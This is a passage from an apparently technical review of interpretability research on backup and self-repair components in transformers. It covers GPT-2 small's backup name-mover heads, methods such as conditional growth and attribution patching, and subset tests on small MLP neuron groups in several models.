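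Normalisation is another possible source of growth, since it can increase the effect of every remaining component after a large removal. Gong and colleagues repeated their test with the normalisation divisors fixed at their intact values. The documented backups kept 81% of their growth, while the average growth of other heads fell from about zero to slightly below zero. The ROC-AUC rose to 0.98, so normalisation had been adding noise rather than creating the result.

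The ranking also depends on having the right primary set. When Gong and colleagues removed random heads whose removal did as much damage as removing the primary ones, the score fell to 0.43, below chance. Adding unrelated heads to the correct set lowered the score gradually, to 0.92 with one and 0.74 with four. These results are good evidence that growth does not merely reflect a damaged model. They also mean that a badly chosen primary group of neurons could hide a real backup.

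### Splitting growth into duplication and recruitment

Freezing the candidate at its intact output separates the two kinds of backup. Write $m_S$ for the margin without the primary set, and $m_{S,\,u\text{ frozen}}$ for the margin when $u$ is also frozen. The cost of removing $u$ after $S$ then splits into two parts:

$$m_S - m_{S \cup \{u\}} = \left[m_S - m_{S,\,u\text{ frozen}}\right] + \left[m_{S,\,u\text{ frozen}} - m_{S \cup \{u\}}\right]$$

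The first bracket is the repair defined earlier, which comes from the candidate's response, and the second is the contribution of its unchanged output once $S$ is removed. In the example with A and B, suppose that removing A while freezing B lowers the logit by 2.5. Of the 3.0 that B contributes without A, 2.0 then comes from its response and 1.0 from its unchanged output. That output contributed 0.2 in the intact model, so the interaction of 2.8 consists of 2.0 from recruitment and 0.8 from the larger effect of B's unchanged output.

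The same calculation applies to the figures Gong and colleagues report for the eight documented backups. Removing the backups causes a loss of 0.30 logits when the primary heads are present and 1.02 when they are absent, so the interaction is 0.72. Freezing the backups after the primary heads are removed causes a loss of 0.57. By these figures, recruitment accounts for about four fifths of the interaction. The split is approximate because the figures come from separate experiments, and normalisation may account for some of the remainder.

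Freezing is harder to interpret when a component had been working against the primary group. Suppose A adds 2 to the margin and a later component E subtracts half of whatever A adds, which leaves 1. If A is removed, E outputs 0 and the margin is 0. Freezing E at its intact output of −1 would make the margin −1, which is 1 lower. E's change therefore reduces the effect of losing A and counts as self-repair. But E is not a backup, because removing it once A is gone has no effect. Its conditional growth is negative, since removing it from the intact model did have an effect.

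Freezing and conditional growth therefore measure different things, and their results agree only weakly. Gong and colleagues compared them across four primary sets, using three forms of prompt for each. The average rank correlation between a head's growth and the repair it carried was 0.12, with a 95% interval of 0.05 to 0.20. Ranking heads by growth found the documented backups well but was a poor guide to how much each head's response contributed.

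A large loss from freezing a group of heads does not necessarily mean that they are backups. This was also true of the heads whose activity correlated with that of the primary heads. Freezing the eight heads ranked highest by AtP\* (a gradient method) caused a loss of 1.36 logits, more than twice the loss from freezing the eight documented backups, and the two groups had no heads in common. Freezing eight random heads caused an average loss of 0.27 logits, but the loss varied widely. The loss from freezing a group therefore needs to be compared with the loss from freezing random heads.

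A backup can be mistaken for an irrelevant component if two components can each take over. When the experimenter freezes one, the other still responds, so the loss is zero. Freezing both together would reveal them, but the experimenter has to suspect both first.

### Other tests on the same toy model

The arrangements from the toy model show which cases each method can tell apart. In this table, the function has strength 1 in the intact model, A is the primary group, and B is the candidate. The irrelevant B never affects the function. Growth is the unsquared difference in effect.

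| Test on B | Independent half | Duplicate | Takeover | Irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss from removing B alone | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Growth in that loss once A is gone | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Loss from freezing B once A is gone | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley value of B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Gain from removing both, then restoring B's intact output | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

No single row separates all four cases. Growth and freezing together show which cases are duplicates and which are takeover. Removing B alone then distinguishes an independent half from an irrelevant group.

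The Shapley value, from game theory, is the average loss from removing a component across all possible orders of removing every component. With duplicates, removing B causes no loss if B is removed first and a loss of 1 if it is removed second, so its value is 0.5. An irrelevant group gets zero, which distinguishes it from a backup, but an independent half and both kinds of backup all get 0.5. The number of orders also grows factorially with the number of components. Gong and colleagues note that Neuron Shapley, which Ghorbani and Zou proposed in 2020, handles this by sampling.

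### Measuring every combination

An experimenter can measure every subset of a small group instead of sampling, as Yavuz did with the 4,096 subsets of 12 neurons. The full table of losses contains every interaction of every order, which is enough to compute exact Shapley values or conditional growth. To exclude noise, Yavuz counted two neurons as interacting only if their joint effect differed from the sum of their separate effects by more than 5% of the whole group's effect. In the study that used low-precision arithmetic, the difference also had to exceed three times the measured noise. But each added neuron doubles the number of subsets to measure, which reaches about a million for 20 neurons and more than a billion for 30.

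How Yavuz chose the 12 neurons is a more serious limit on finding backups. Yavuz used ablation effects and gradient estimates, and a completely dormant backup scores zero on both, so it would probably never enter the group. An exhaustive search inside the group can show how its members share the computation, but it reveals little about the neurons outside it.

Gong and colleagues added up each head's pairwise interactions with the three primary heads and got a ROC-AUC of 0.93, almost as good as the 0.94 from conditional growth. The pairwise measurements took 567 passes, compared with 283 for conditional growth, not counting the shared intact run. They also miss higher-order redundancy completely. For the three duplicates above, the pairwise interactions sum to zero even when both A and C are in the primary set.

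### Gradients and co-activation

Attribution patching (AtP) estimates the effect of zeroing a component by multiplying its activation by the gradient of the margin. One forward and one backward pass give estimates for every component. The estimate can fail if a component supports the answer directly while later layers counteract that support, because the two contributions to the gradient cancel. AtP\*, by Kramár and colleagues, corrects for this with GradDrop, which blocks the gradient through one layer at a time to keep the cancellation from masking the component's effect.

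That correction helps with primary components whose effect self-repair hides, but not with the backup $b$ in the proof, whose gradient is zero along every path. Gong and colleagues applied the gradient methods to the intact model and to the model without its primary heads, and also took the difference between the two results. The ROC-AUC scores for the eight documented backups were as follows.

| Score | Intact | Primary heads removed | Difference |
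|---|---|---|---|
| AtP | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| AtP\* with GradDrop | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| Fisher energy of ablation | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.94 |

The results vary much less between the three methods than between the columns, so comparing the two states matters more than the choice of score. The advantage over intact-state gradients also depends on the set-up. In the earlier version of the preprint, AtP\* on the intact model reached 0.82, compared with 0.91 for conditional growth.

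For MLP neurons, the 0.91 in the first row may be the most useful figure in the table, because taking the difference between two AtP runs needs only a few passes regardless of the number of neurons, while conditional growth would take hours. Gong and colleagues tested the AtP difference only on heads, and it has the known weakness that the gradient captures only changes along the chosen margin. In a simulation with planted backups, the gradient score on the model without its primaries was 0.95 when most of a backup's effect lay in the answer's direction, but 0.59 when only a tenth of it did. Conditional growth scored 0.90 in both cases.

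A simple correlation did almost as well without removing anything. Gong and colleagues ranked heads by how closely the size of their output followed that of the primary heads across prompts, and this co-activation measure scored 0.93. So there is some sign of these backups in the intact model. Part of that 0.93 reflects position, however, because all eight backups are in layers 9 to 11. Among only the heads in those layers, co-activation scored 0.78 and conditional growth scored 0.91. Co-activation is also not evidence of causation, because components can be active together while performing different functions.

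### Searching for OR gates

Chen and colleagues look for redundancy among a circuit's connections by running both the corrupting search and the restoring search and keeping the same number of connections from each. Connections that only the restoring search finds go into OR gates. Those that only the corrupting search finds go into AND gates, because restoring just one of two necessary inputs has no effect. Connections that both searches find are ADDERs.

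To check the labels in GPT-2 small, Chen and colleagues removed one or two connections into the same component, 30 times for each component. Removing a single OR connection had little effect on KL divergence, as expected. However, some ADDERs get the wrong label if one search's circuit keeps many more connections than the other's. The components were heads and whole MLP layers, so the test does not show how well the method would work for small groups of neurons.

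Another limit, shown in the last row of the toy table, is that a search for OR gates can find parallel redundancy but miss pure takeover. Restoring a component means copying in its activation from the clean run. A duplicate has a useful activation to copy, but a backup that is inactive in the clean run does not.

### Interactions hidden in a single patch

Vaidyanathan and colleagues explain why the two searches can disagree even about a single head. Let $Y(\text{clean})$ be the margin on the clean prompt and $Y(\text{corrupt})$ the margin on a corrupted one. Corrupting a component $M$ in the clean run has the effect $Y(\text{clean}) - Y(\text{clean}, M\text{ corrupted})$. Restoring it in the corrupted run has the effect $Y(\text{corrupt}, M\text{ restored}) - Y(\text{corrupt})$. The first effect minus the second is an interaction between $M$ and the rest of the model. The usual practice of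 corrupting parts of a clean run includes this interaction in each component's score.

The interaction can be nearly as large as the effect. For one primary head in GPT-2 small, restoring it raised the margin by 2.58, but corrupting it lowered the margin by only 0.29, an interaction of −2.28. A duplicate would produce a negative value like this, because the head matters less when everything else is intact.

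A negative interaction with the rest of the model does not show which group a backup covers for. Four of the documented backups behave much like the primary heads and had negative interactions with the rest of the model, but when Vaidyanathan and colleagues corrupted the primary group first, the effects of three of them changed by at most 0.02. Another backup had an interaction of only −0.07 with the rest of the model, yet its effect grew from 0.05 to 0.31 once the primary group was corrupted. A single-component test would have missed this backup, and only corrupting both groups together showed which group it backs up.

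The result also depends on the corrupted prompt. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the interaction shrinks as the clean and corrupted activations get closer, and that it vanishes if the later layers respond linearly between them. When the corrupted prompt only swapped the two names, the corrupting and restoring tests ranked GPT-2 small's heads almost identically, with a correlation of 0.92. With three unrelated names in the prompt, the correlation fell to 0.51. Comparing the two tests on very similar prompts could therefore show almost no interaction in a model that has plenty of redundancy.

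## What do backups among attention heads look like?

Researchers have identified backups head by head in only one circuit. It is in GPT-2 small, and it completes prompts like "Mary and John went to the store, and John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced it to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Over 100,000 prompts, the model preferred the right name 99.3% of the time, by an average of 3.56 logits.

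### The name movers

The circuit works by elimination. At the second "John", one set of heads detects that the name has already occurred. Another set carries this information to the end of the prompt, where it steers the name-mover heads away from "John". The name movers attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output.

The three name movers are heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, where the first number is the layer and the second is the head, both counted from zero. On average they give 59% of their attention to the right name. To check that they copy names in general, Wang and colleagues took the model's representation of a name after the first MLP layer and passed it through each head's value and output weights. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Two other heads, 10.7 and 11.10, also attend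 to the right name but lower its logit.

### Eight replacements

Most kinds of head in the circuit come in several copies, so Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once to check whether they had missed any others. To their surprise, the margin fell by only 5%. They used mean ablation, with averages taken over prompts that had the same wording but three unrelated names.

Wang and colleagues then repeated their search for heads that directly affect the output. Heads that had contributed slightly before now contributed the most, and they named eight of these backup name movers. They selected heads that belonged to no other group and had an effect above 2%, a choice they call arbitrary.

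In the intact model, only four of the eight backup heads (9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10) behave much like name movers. Heads 10.2 and 11.9 attend equally to both names and copy both. Head 11.2 attends more to the first "John", and head 9.7 attends to the second.

Their positions also limit which removals they can respond to. Heads 9.0 and 9.7 are in the same layer as the two earliest name movers, 9.6 and 9.9, so their output can't change when the name movers are removed. If these two backups matter more after the removal, it is because later components or the final normalisation process the same output differently. The four backups in layer 10 can respond to the loss of 9.6 and 9.9 but not of 10.0, and only the two in layer 11 can respond to the loss of all three. So at most six of the eight backups can be cases of recruitment.

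### What changes when the name movers are gone

Gong and colleagues set the name mover heads' outputs to zero and measured how other heads took over. They computed each head's direct contribution, which is how much its output, passed straight to the unembedding, raises the right name's logit relative to the wrong name's.

| | Intact model | Without the name movers | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
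| Eight backups | 0.57 | 1.68 | +1.11 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 | +1.16 |
| Margin of the right name | 2.57 | 2.29 | −0.28 |

The name movers' direct contribution was almost as large as the margin itself, yet removing them reduced the margin by only 0.28 logits. The labelled backups supplied about half of the remaining heads' compensation, and unlabelled heads supplied the rest.

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explains part of that other half. It studied the two heads that lower the right name's logit and found that one of them, head 10.7, mainly stops the model from repeating words too readily, on ordinary text as well as in this task. After "All's fair in love and", for example, earlier components predict "love" again. The head attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely. In the name task, it suppresses the name that the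 name movers predict. Without the name movers there is much less to suppress, so the margin recovers by itself. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the self-repair among later heads to these two heads.

Suppression heads are not backups in the sense used here. Like component E in the earlier example, they help by no longer subtracting, and the function doesn't depend on them once the name movers are gone. However, Wang and colleagues saw head 10.7's effect turn slightly positive after the removal, perhaps because it then suppresses the wrong name instead.

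Joint removal gives stronger evidence that the labelled backups matter. When Gong and colleagues removed all eleven heads together, the margin fell by 1.30 logits, although the eleven single-head losses add up to only 0.67. For random sets of the same size, the joint loss was close to the sum of the single-head losses. Freezing the backups caused a loss of 0.57, which shows that the repair also depended partly on their ability to respond.

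About half of the margin remained after all eleven heads were removed, and the model still chose the right name 71% of the time. MLP layers may produce some of the remaining margin. In early tests, Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small could still do the task after losing any one MLP layer except the first, but not after losing all the later ones together. This could mean that the MLP layers cover for one another, or just that each contributes a little, but Wang and colleagues did not pursue the question.

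### A gradual response

To see whether the backups also respond to partial losses, Gong and colleagues turned the name movers down in steps.

| Share of name movers' output removed | Margin | Size of backups' output (intact = 1) | Average loss from then removing one backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.58 | 1.000 | 0.047 |
| 25% | 2.50 | 1.038 | 0.062 |
| 50% | 2.44 | 1.077 | 0.076 |
| 75% | 2.40 | 1.114 | 0.090 |
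| 100% | 2.36 | 1.150 | 0.104 |

The last two columns both rise in nearly equal steps. Random heads hardly changed in size, and removing one never had much effect. The equal steps look like the straight-line response that Ahmad and colleagues found for most downstream units in their true-or-false task. But these are averages over eight heads, and several heads that each switched on at a different point could also produce a straight line.

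Removing the name movers increased the backups' output by only 15%, but tripled their direct contribution to the answer. (The two backups in layer 9 can't change, so if the 15% is a plain average, the other six grew by about 20%.) The backups were therefore already active in the intact model, and the main change was in how much of their output favoured the right name. Head 10.6 is typical. With the name movers in place, it gave 29% of its attention to the right name but contributed only 0.07 logits directly. After the removal it contributed 0.21. Over all eight backups, attention to the right name averaged 19%, compared with 3% for other heads.

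### How well can a search recover them?

In Gong and colleagues' test, conditional growth recovered the eight labels with a ROC-AUC of 0.941 (interval 0.89 to 0.99). AtP\* with GradDrop, the best of the gradient methods on the intact model, scored 0.665 (0.47 to 0.83). The intervals are wide because there are so few positives, but they don't overlap. Two other measures of the intact model did about as well as conditional growth. Co-activation scored 0.93, and ranking heads by how much attention they gave the right name scored 0.96, though that ranking requires knowing what name movers attend to.

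The result held under most changes to the set-up. Two other sentence patterns gave scores of 0.93 and 0.92, other replacement values gave 0.96 to 0.97, and removing only the strongest name mover gave 0.94. The result did not hold when other heads were removed in place of the name movers. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 sets closest to the name movers in depth, damage to the margin and overall effect on the output. With these as the primary set, the score averaged about 0.40, which is below chance.

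A high ROC-AUC is less useful to someone who wants a short list. Only four of the eight labelled backups were among the eight highest-ranked heads, and six were in the top 20, where random ranking would put about one. Dividing the two effects instead of subtracting them put between five and six in the top eight and all eight in the top 20. Gong and colleagues keep subtraction as the default, partly because division becomes unstable when the effect in the intact model is close to zero.

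Some of the apparent errors may be backups that Wang and colleagues did not label. Gong and colleagues assembled their second set of likely backups without removing anything, and two of its five members, 11.1 and 11.6, were not on the original list. As a group, the five responded to the loss of the name movers much more than similar heads from the same layers did. The published circuit also has gaps. Wang and colleagues searched for the worst case and found sets of heads whose removal from both the circuit and the whole model left their margins 3.09 logits apart.

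Another way to judge a search is to remove the heads it finds. Gong and colleagues removed the name movers along with either the eight highest-ranked heads or the eight labelled backups, and the resulting margins differed by 0.99 logits on average. They call this a close match, but eight random heads gave a difference of 1.24, so the selected heads did only slightly better on this measure. Their advantage is clearer over the whole vocabulary, where the KL divergence was 0.17 for the selected heads and 0.47 for random ones.

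### Eight other models

No other model has labelled backups, so Gong and colleagues used a different test on eight models with between 160 million and eight billion parameters. They tested induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence. If "B" followed "A" earlier in the text, these heads raise the logit of "B" when "A" appears again. Gong and colleagues removed the four strongest induction heads in each model together with ten more heads, which they chose by different methods. They then measured how much this lowered the probability of the correct tokens in a repeated random sequence. In the table, 1 means that removing the chosen ten did as much damage as removing ten random heads.

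| Model | Conditional growth | Largest effect in intact model | AtP\* | Next ten induction heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 1.88 | 2.04 | 1.89 | 1.91 |
| Pythia-410M | 6.57 | 6.56 | 4.41 | 4.87 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 4.98 | 3.94 | 3.76 | 3.74 |
| GPT-Neo-1.3B | 4.60 | 8.76 | 7.68 | 6.94 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.99 | 2.74 | 2.12 | 2.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.46 | 3.15 | 22.36 | 3.68 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 2.80 | 2.55 | 3.52 | 4.05 |
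| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.89 | 3.82 | 2.11 | 1.84 |
| Average over model families | 6.70 | 4.20 | 6.86 | 3.75 |

Conditional growth beat random choice in every model. It had no clear advantage over AtP\*, which doesn't use the removal of the primary heads and had a slightly higher average. Qwen2.5-7B alone accounts for much of both averages.

This is weak evidence for backups. The test measures the total damage after the primary heads and the ten others are removed, not how much more the ten matter once the primary heads are removed. An induction head that always contributed would also score well. The table shows that many heads contribute to induction in these models, but parallel redundancy or simple addition would explain that as well as takeover would.

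### Why would training produce backups?

Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout causes backup heads to form. Dropout is a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it can't rely too heavily on any one of them, and a model trained this way might well learn backups. They did not test this hypothesis. Doing so would have required training comparable models with and without dropout.

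Dropout can't be the whole explanation for self-repair, because McDougall and colleagues report evidence of copy suppression in models trained without it. Copy suppression heads will compensate for a lost name mover whether or not training included dropout. But McDougall and colleagues also found that backup name movers work by a different mechanism, so dropout could still explain the backup name movers.

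The backups might instead be a by-product of looking at one narrow task. Wang and colleagues think that training is unlikely to select perfectly redundant parts, but that parts with different jobs may overlap on a small subset of the training text. The varied behaviour of the eight heads fits this explanation, as does a measurement by Gong and colleagues. For each head, less than 1% of the effect on the output (in Fisher energy) lay along the direction that separates the two names. Even on these prompts, then, most of the heads' effect on the prediction isn't about choosing between Mary and John.

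A third explanation is iterative inference, the idea that each layer improves the prediction from whatever state the earlier layers leave it in. A later head would then do less when earlier heads have already done the job, and more when they haven't. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) gives some support for this hypothesis. Heads in different layers often perform similar tasks, and some heads, such as 21.1 in GPT-2 medium, are "self-repressing", which suggests that their output may also act as a signal that the task is done. However, the paper also reports much evidence against the hypothesis.

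McDougall and colleagues found that the residual stream direction that encodes the right name's logit has little effect on self-repair. This casts doubt on the simplest version of the idea, that a backup head detects when the right name already has a high logit. It is still unclear what the backup heads respond to.

Kerce (2026), in *Engineering Verifiable Modularity in Transformers via Per-Layer Supervision*, blames the training objective. Ordinary training scores only the final prediction, so later layers can end up duplicating earlier ones instead of learning distinct functions. Kerce therefore trained a model to predict the next token from every layer, with the loss

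$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{L-1} + 0.1 \sum_{\ell=0}^{L-2} \frac{\ell+1}{L}\, \mathcal{L}_\ell$$

where $\mathcal{L}_\ell$ is the prediction loss at layer $\ell$ and $L$ is the number of layers. A control model had the same architecture and training data but only the first term. Both had six layers of six heads, with some unusual features meant to limit redundancy, and learned from school-level instructional text.

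Removing two heads that track names and other entities lowered performance on a capitalisation task by 11.4% in the model with per-layer supervision and by 2.1% in the control. Removing two other heads lowered performance on a gendered-pronoun task by 2.0% in the model with per-layer supervision and by 0.3% in the control. Kerce concludes that per-layer supervision exposes functions that redundancy normally hides.

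The tests were small, with eight prompts for capitalisation and 16 for gender. The largest ratio Kerce reports, 23 to 1, comes from a third task with 50 prompts, where removing heads changed the probability of the right answer by 1.15 percentage points in one model and 0.05 in the other. The intervals for both changes include zero. Kerce also removed heads with the same numbers in both models, although the same function can be in different heads in two separately trained models. Removing the entity heads hurt the gender task by 3.3% in the control and 0.2% in the supervised model, so the control wasn't generally better protected.

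Kerce removed heads only from the last layer. No later head could have responded, so recruitment among heads can't explain why the control lost so little. Either other components were already doing the same work, or these heads did not matter much to the control. Removing a second group of heads along with the first would help distinguish these possibilities, but Kerce does not report such a test.

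## Do neuron groups take over from one another?

Three relevant preprints from 2026 removed or overwrote groups of MLP neurons. One found six neurons that compensate for each other when only one or two are missing. None of the three observed a quiet group becoming active after another group was removed, and only one searched specifically for such a group.

### The six neurons behind "an"

Shilov and colleagues tested the six "an" neurons in Llama-3.1-8B more thoroughly than any of their other groups. Of the 20,339 prompts on which the group passed their causal tests, 99.7% ended in "an", so the group's function is unusually clear. They sampled 8,000 prompts ending in "an", whether or not the group had passed on them, and zeroed the six neurons at the last token. The median KL divergence from the intact model's prediction was 4.99. The intact model gave its top token an average probability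 of 0.57, and zeroing the neurons changed that token's probability by 0.42 on average. After "Diagnostic services play an", for example, the intact model predicts "essential" with a probability of 0.75, but without the six neurons its top prediction is "crucial". Zeroing six random neurons had almost no effect on most prompts.

On most of these prompts, then, nothing else in the model made up for the loss of the whole group. Every other neuron in the six layers and all 17 later layers were still running and could have compensated.

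Shilov and colleagues also zeroed all the MLP neurons in the six layers except four "always on" neurons, which rank among the most influential on more than a fifth of all prompts. The median KL was 3.15, lower than when they zeroed the six neurons alone. This is further evidence against backup, because if the other neurons in those layers had been backing up the six, removing them as well should have increased the damage. Perhaps some of the other neurons promote common words such as "crucial", and the six normally outweigh them.

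Removing the group of "an" neurons had little effect on a minority of prompts, including common expressions such as "to give you an", where the next word is "example". Something else in the model must supply "example" there. It could be a neuron group that always promotes this phrase, or one that responds when the "an" neurons are missing, but Shilov and colleagues did not remove anything else to find out.

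### All 64 combinations

To see how the six neurons work together, Shilov and colleagues tested all 64 subsets of the group on 100 prompts where the group had passed the tests. They kept the other MLP neurons in the six layers switched off, except for the four always-on ones. The results therefore describe redundancy within the group when the switched-off neurons could not compensate.

The group has one neuron in each of layers 2, 5, 8, 12, 13 and 14. With all six present, the mean KL divergence from the intact prediction was 0.06. Removing any one of them left it between 0.06 and 0.07, while removing all six raised it to 4.56.

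The layer-14 neuron (number 11,888 in its layer) does the most by itself. When it was the only one of the six left, KL was 0.68. Adding the layer-5 neuron brought KL down to 0.07, almost as good as the full group. Four of the five pairs containing the layer-14 neuron had a KL below 0.5. But the model could also do without this neuron, since KL was about 0.2 when only the layer-5 and layer-12 neurons were left.

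These numbers imply that the group contains two separate pairs of neurons that can each preserve much of the prediction. One pair is the layer-5 and layer-12 neurons. The other is the layer-14 neuron and one from layer 2, 8 or 13, because at least two of those three pairings must bring KL below 0.5.

The neurons also act as backups, in that removing one raises KL more when others are already gone. Removing the layer-5 neuron from the full group raised KL by about 0.01 at most. Once the layer-14 neuron was gone, removing the layer-5 neuron raised KL by almost 0.6, to 0.65. Removing the layer-12 neuron as well raised it to 2.20. The increases from removing each of the six neurons alone add up to roughly 0.1 or less, compared with 4.50 for removing all six together.

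### Interaction or surplus?

Shilov and colleagues call this pattern redundant voting. But softmax saturates, so KL cannot show whether the neurons' contributions interact or simply add up to more than is necessary for the prediction.

A simple model shows how much of the pattern addition can explain. Let $P$ be the total probability of words that begin with a vowel, and let $s = \ln\frac{P}{1-P}$ be the corresponding log-odds. Suppose each neuron adds a fixed amount to $s$ and doesn't affect the relative probabilities of the vowel words. After "an", $P$ is close to 1 in the intact model. Removing neurons then multiplies the probability of every likely word by roughly the new value of $P$, so

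$$\mathrm{KL} \approx -\ln P = \ln(1 + e^{-s})$$

Let $s$ be −4.5 without any of the six neurons. The layer-14 neuron adds 4.6 to $s$, the layer-5 neuron 4.4, the layer-12 neuron 1.9, and the other three a combined 2.5. The predictions in the table also include 0.06 for the damage that remains with all six present.

| Neurons kept, by layer | $s$ | KL predicted by addition | KL measured |
|---|---|---|---|
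| None | −4.5 | 4.57 | 4.56 |
| 14 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| 5, 14 | 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 5, 12 | 1.8 | 0.21 | about 0.2 |
| 2, 8, 13 | −2.0 | 2.19 | 2.20 |
| 2, 8, 12, 13 | −0.1 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| All except 14 | 4.3 | 0.07 | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| All six | 8.9 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

The five amounts were fitted to the first five rows, and the last row matches by construction, so only two rows test the model. The model also treats 100 different prompts as identical. Still, it reproduces the main features of the data without any interaction between neurons. Losing the layer-14 neuron cuts the log-odds from 8.9 to 4.3, but $P$ stays above 98%.

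The six neurons could therefore contribute independently to the logits but look like near-duplicates in the probabilities, because softmax saturates like the readout in the earlier toy example. Measuring the log-odds for the same 64 subsets would distinguish surplus from interaction. If the contributions add, removing the layer-5 neuron lowers the log-odds by the same amount whether or not the layer-14 neuron is present. If removing it lowers the log-odds more when the layer-14 neuron is absent, the neurons interact.

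The order of the layers also rules out the possibility that the other five layers compensate for the loss of the strongest neuron. That neuron is in the last of the six layers, so removing it cannot change the output of the earlier ones. The prediction survives either because those five layers were already contributing enough or because components after layer 14 respond to the removal.

### Groups with less redundancy

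Shilov and colleagues ran the same subset test on three other groups and found that redundancy varies. The clearest contrast is a group of seven neurons in layers 23 to 27 that copies names from earlier in the text. In one example, the model repeats "Delta" from the filename Delta.exe, but without the group it predicts "location". Removing one layer-23 neuron while keeping the other six raised mean KL from 0.05 to 7.37.

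Some of those six are in later layers, so they could have responded to the loss, but they did not make up for it. The neuron may still have a backup outside the group. The test had already switched off the other MLP neurons in the group's four layers, so any backup among them would have been off too.

The other two groups have nine neurons each. One detects the plural ending "-s" and the other chooses between "is" and "are" after "there". In their charts of these groups, Shilov and colleagues highlight the subsets that keep two neurons in layers 0 and 1 for the plural, and one in layer 19 for "there". This highlighting does not show that the neurons are irreplaceable, because the chart for "an" highlights the layer-14 neuron in the same way, and that group can lose the neuron with almost no damage.

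The tests that a group had to pass also make it hard to find backups between groups. A group counted as necessary on a prompt only if removing it produced a KL of at least 0.7, so a group that another could completely replace would fail and drop out of the results. The search also links neurons that are influential on the same prompts, so it would tend to merge two groups that always work together. The collection is therefore a good place to look for redundancy within groups, but the absence of backup pairs from it is only weak evidence that none exist.

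### From "Scar" to "Simba"

The *Lion King* riddle in Yavuz's second study comes from a demonstration in *Neural networks are already clean*, a 2026 essay by Nick Cammarata published by the interpretability company Goodfire. By Yavuz's account, the model Qwen3-32B answered "Scar" to a riddle about the Pride Lands, where the film is set. The demonstration removed 18 neurons in a "Lion King" group in an attribution graph, a map of the components that influence an answer. The model then answered "Simba", and the probability of "Scar" was 0.24. Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers left the probability of "Scar" at 0.91.

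The demonstration shows that the 18 neurons matter and that any backup they have was too weak to keep "Scar" as the top prediction. It doesn't show whether all 18 are needed. Yavuz notes that the essay doesn't report how the neurons were removed, how the group's size was chosen or what happens when only some of them are removed.

Yavuz tested how much of such a group is necessary, using three models with one to two billion parameters because the original model was too large for the available hardware. Each question required two steps. To answer "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", a model must first identify Simba, the bridge, and then answer "Scar". Another question asked for the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower is located, with "France" as the bridge and "Paris" as the answer. The models knew nearly every fact but combined them correctly for only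 about half of the 20 questions. Yavuz kept the questions that a model answered correctly by a margin of at least one logit.

For each remaining question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons. For every subset of them, Yavuz replaced the neurons' activations with their values when the model was given only the first step, such as "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" The answer counted as flipped if the bridge then scored higher than the correct answer.

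| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions tested | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| Flipped by patching all 12 neurons | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Flipped by patching 12 random neurons | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Smallest flipping subset, *The Lion King* | 4 | 8 | 7 |
| Smallest flipping subset, median (range) | 4 (1 to 6) | 2 (1 to 8) | 2 (1 to 7) |
| Flipped questions with disjoint flipping subsets | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 |
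| Subset effect relative to sum of single effects | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Interacting pairs | 4 of 726 | 7 of 726 | 11 of 660 |

Disjoint subsets share no neurons. The figures of about 0.8 are slopes from a fit across all subsets, and they mean that a subset's effect was typically about 80% of the sum of its neurons' separate effects. Changing the answer rarely required the full group of 12, and in many cases either of two disjoint subsets could change it.

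Yavuz identified the disjoint subsets by their margins, without having the models write out their answers. Yavuz did run that check on four of the four-neuron subsets in Qwen3-1.7B for the *Lion King* question. All four produced "Simba", but they shared the same two neurons, so they were not disjoint.

### Why these alternatives are not backups

When two disjoint subsets can each change an answer, their relationship is close to the opposite of backup. If B backed up A, patching A would leave "Scar" in place because B would keep supporting it. In Yavuz's results, patching either subset changes the answer even though the other is untouched, so neither can make up for the other.

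The interaction measure $I_{AB}$ from the toy example is 1 when A and B are duplicates or one takes over from the other, but it is $1 - 1 - 1 = -1$ when both are necessary, as in an AND gate.

If neurons back one another up, the damage from removing them together should exceed the sum of their separate effects. This was true of the six "an" neurons when measured by KL divergence, but the joint effects of Yavuz's 12 neurons were smaller than the sum.

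Disjoint flipping subsets can also arise without an AND gate, when neurons act independently and the answer changes at a threshold. Suppose each of 12 neurons lowers the correct answer's lead by one logit. If the lead is 4.5, any five neurons flip the answer, and the group contains two separate sets of five. If the lead grows to 6.5, it takes seven of the same neurons, and any two sets of seven share at least two, so no two flipping subsets are disjoint.

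Yavuz's results follow this pattern. Across the three models, 13 of the 15 flipped questions with an initial margin below 4 logits had disjoint flipping subsets, compared with 4 of the 13 with larger margins. The full group failed to flip four questions, all with margins of at least 4.6. Yavuz calls the link with confidence exploratory, having chosen the cut-off of 4 after seeing the results for Qwen3-1.7B. Questions with small and large margins might also differ in other ways. Comparing only the seven questions that all three models could answer doesn't remove this problem, because Qwen3-1.7B had both the fewest disjoint alternatives and the largest margins.

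A threshold and simple addition don't fully explain the results. If all the neurons pushed in the same direction and their effects added, two disjoint subsets could each overcome the margin only if the full group's effect was more than twice the margin. The median effect of the full group was 1.89 times the margin in Llama-3.2-1B and 1.82 times in Gemma-3-1B. Yet most of the flipped questions in both models had disjoint flipping subsets, so the effects of the two subsets must overlap in some of these questions. This agrees with the slopes below 1.

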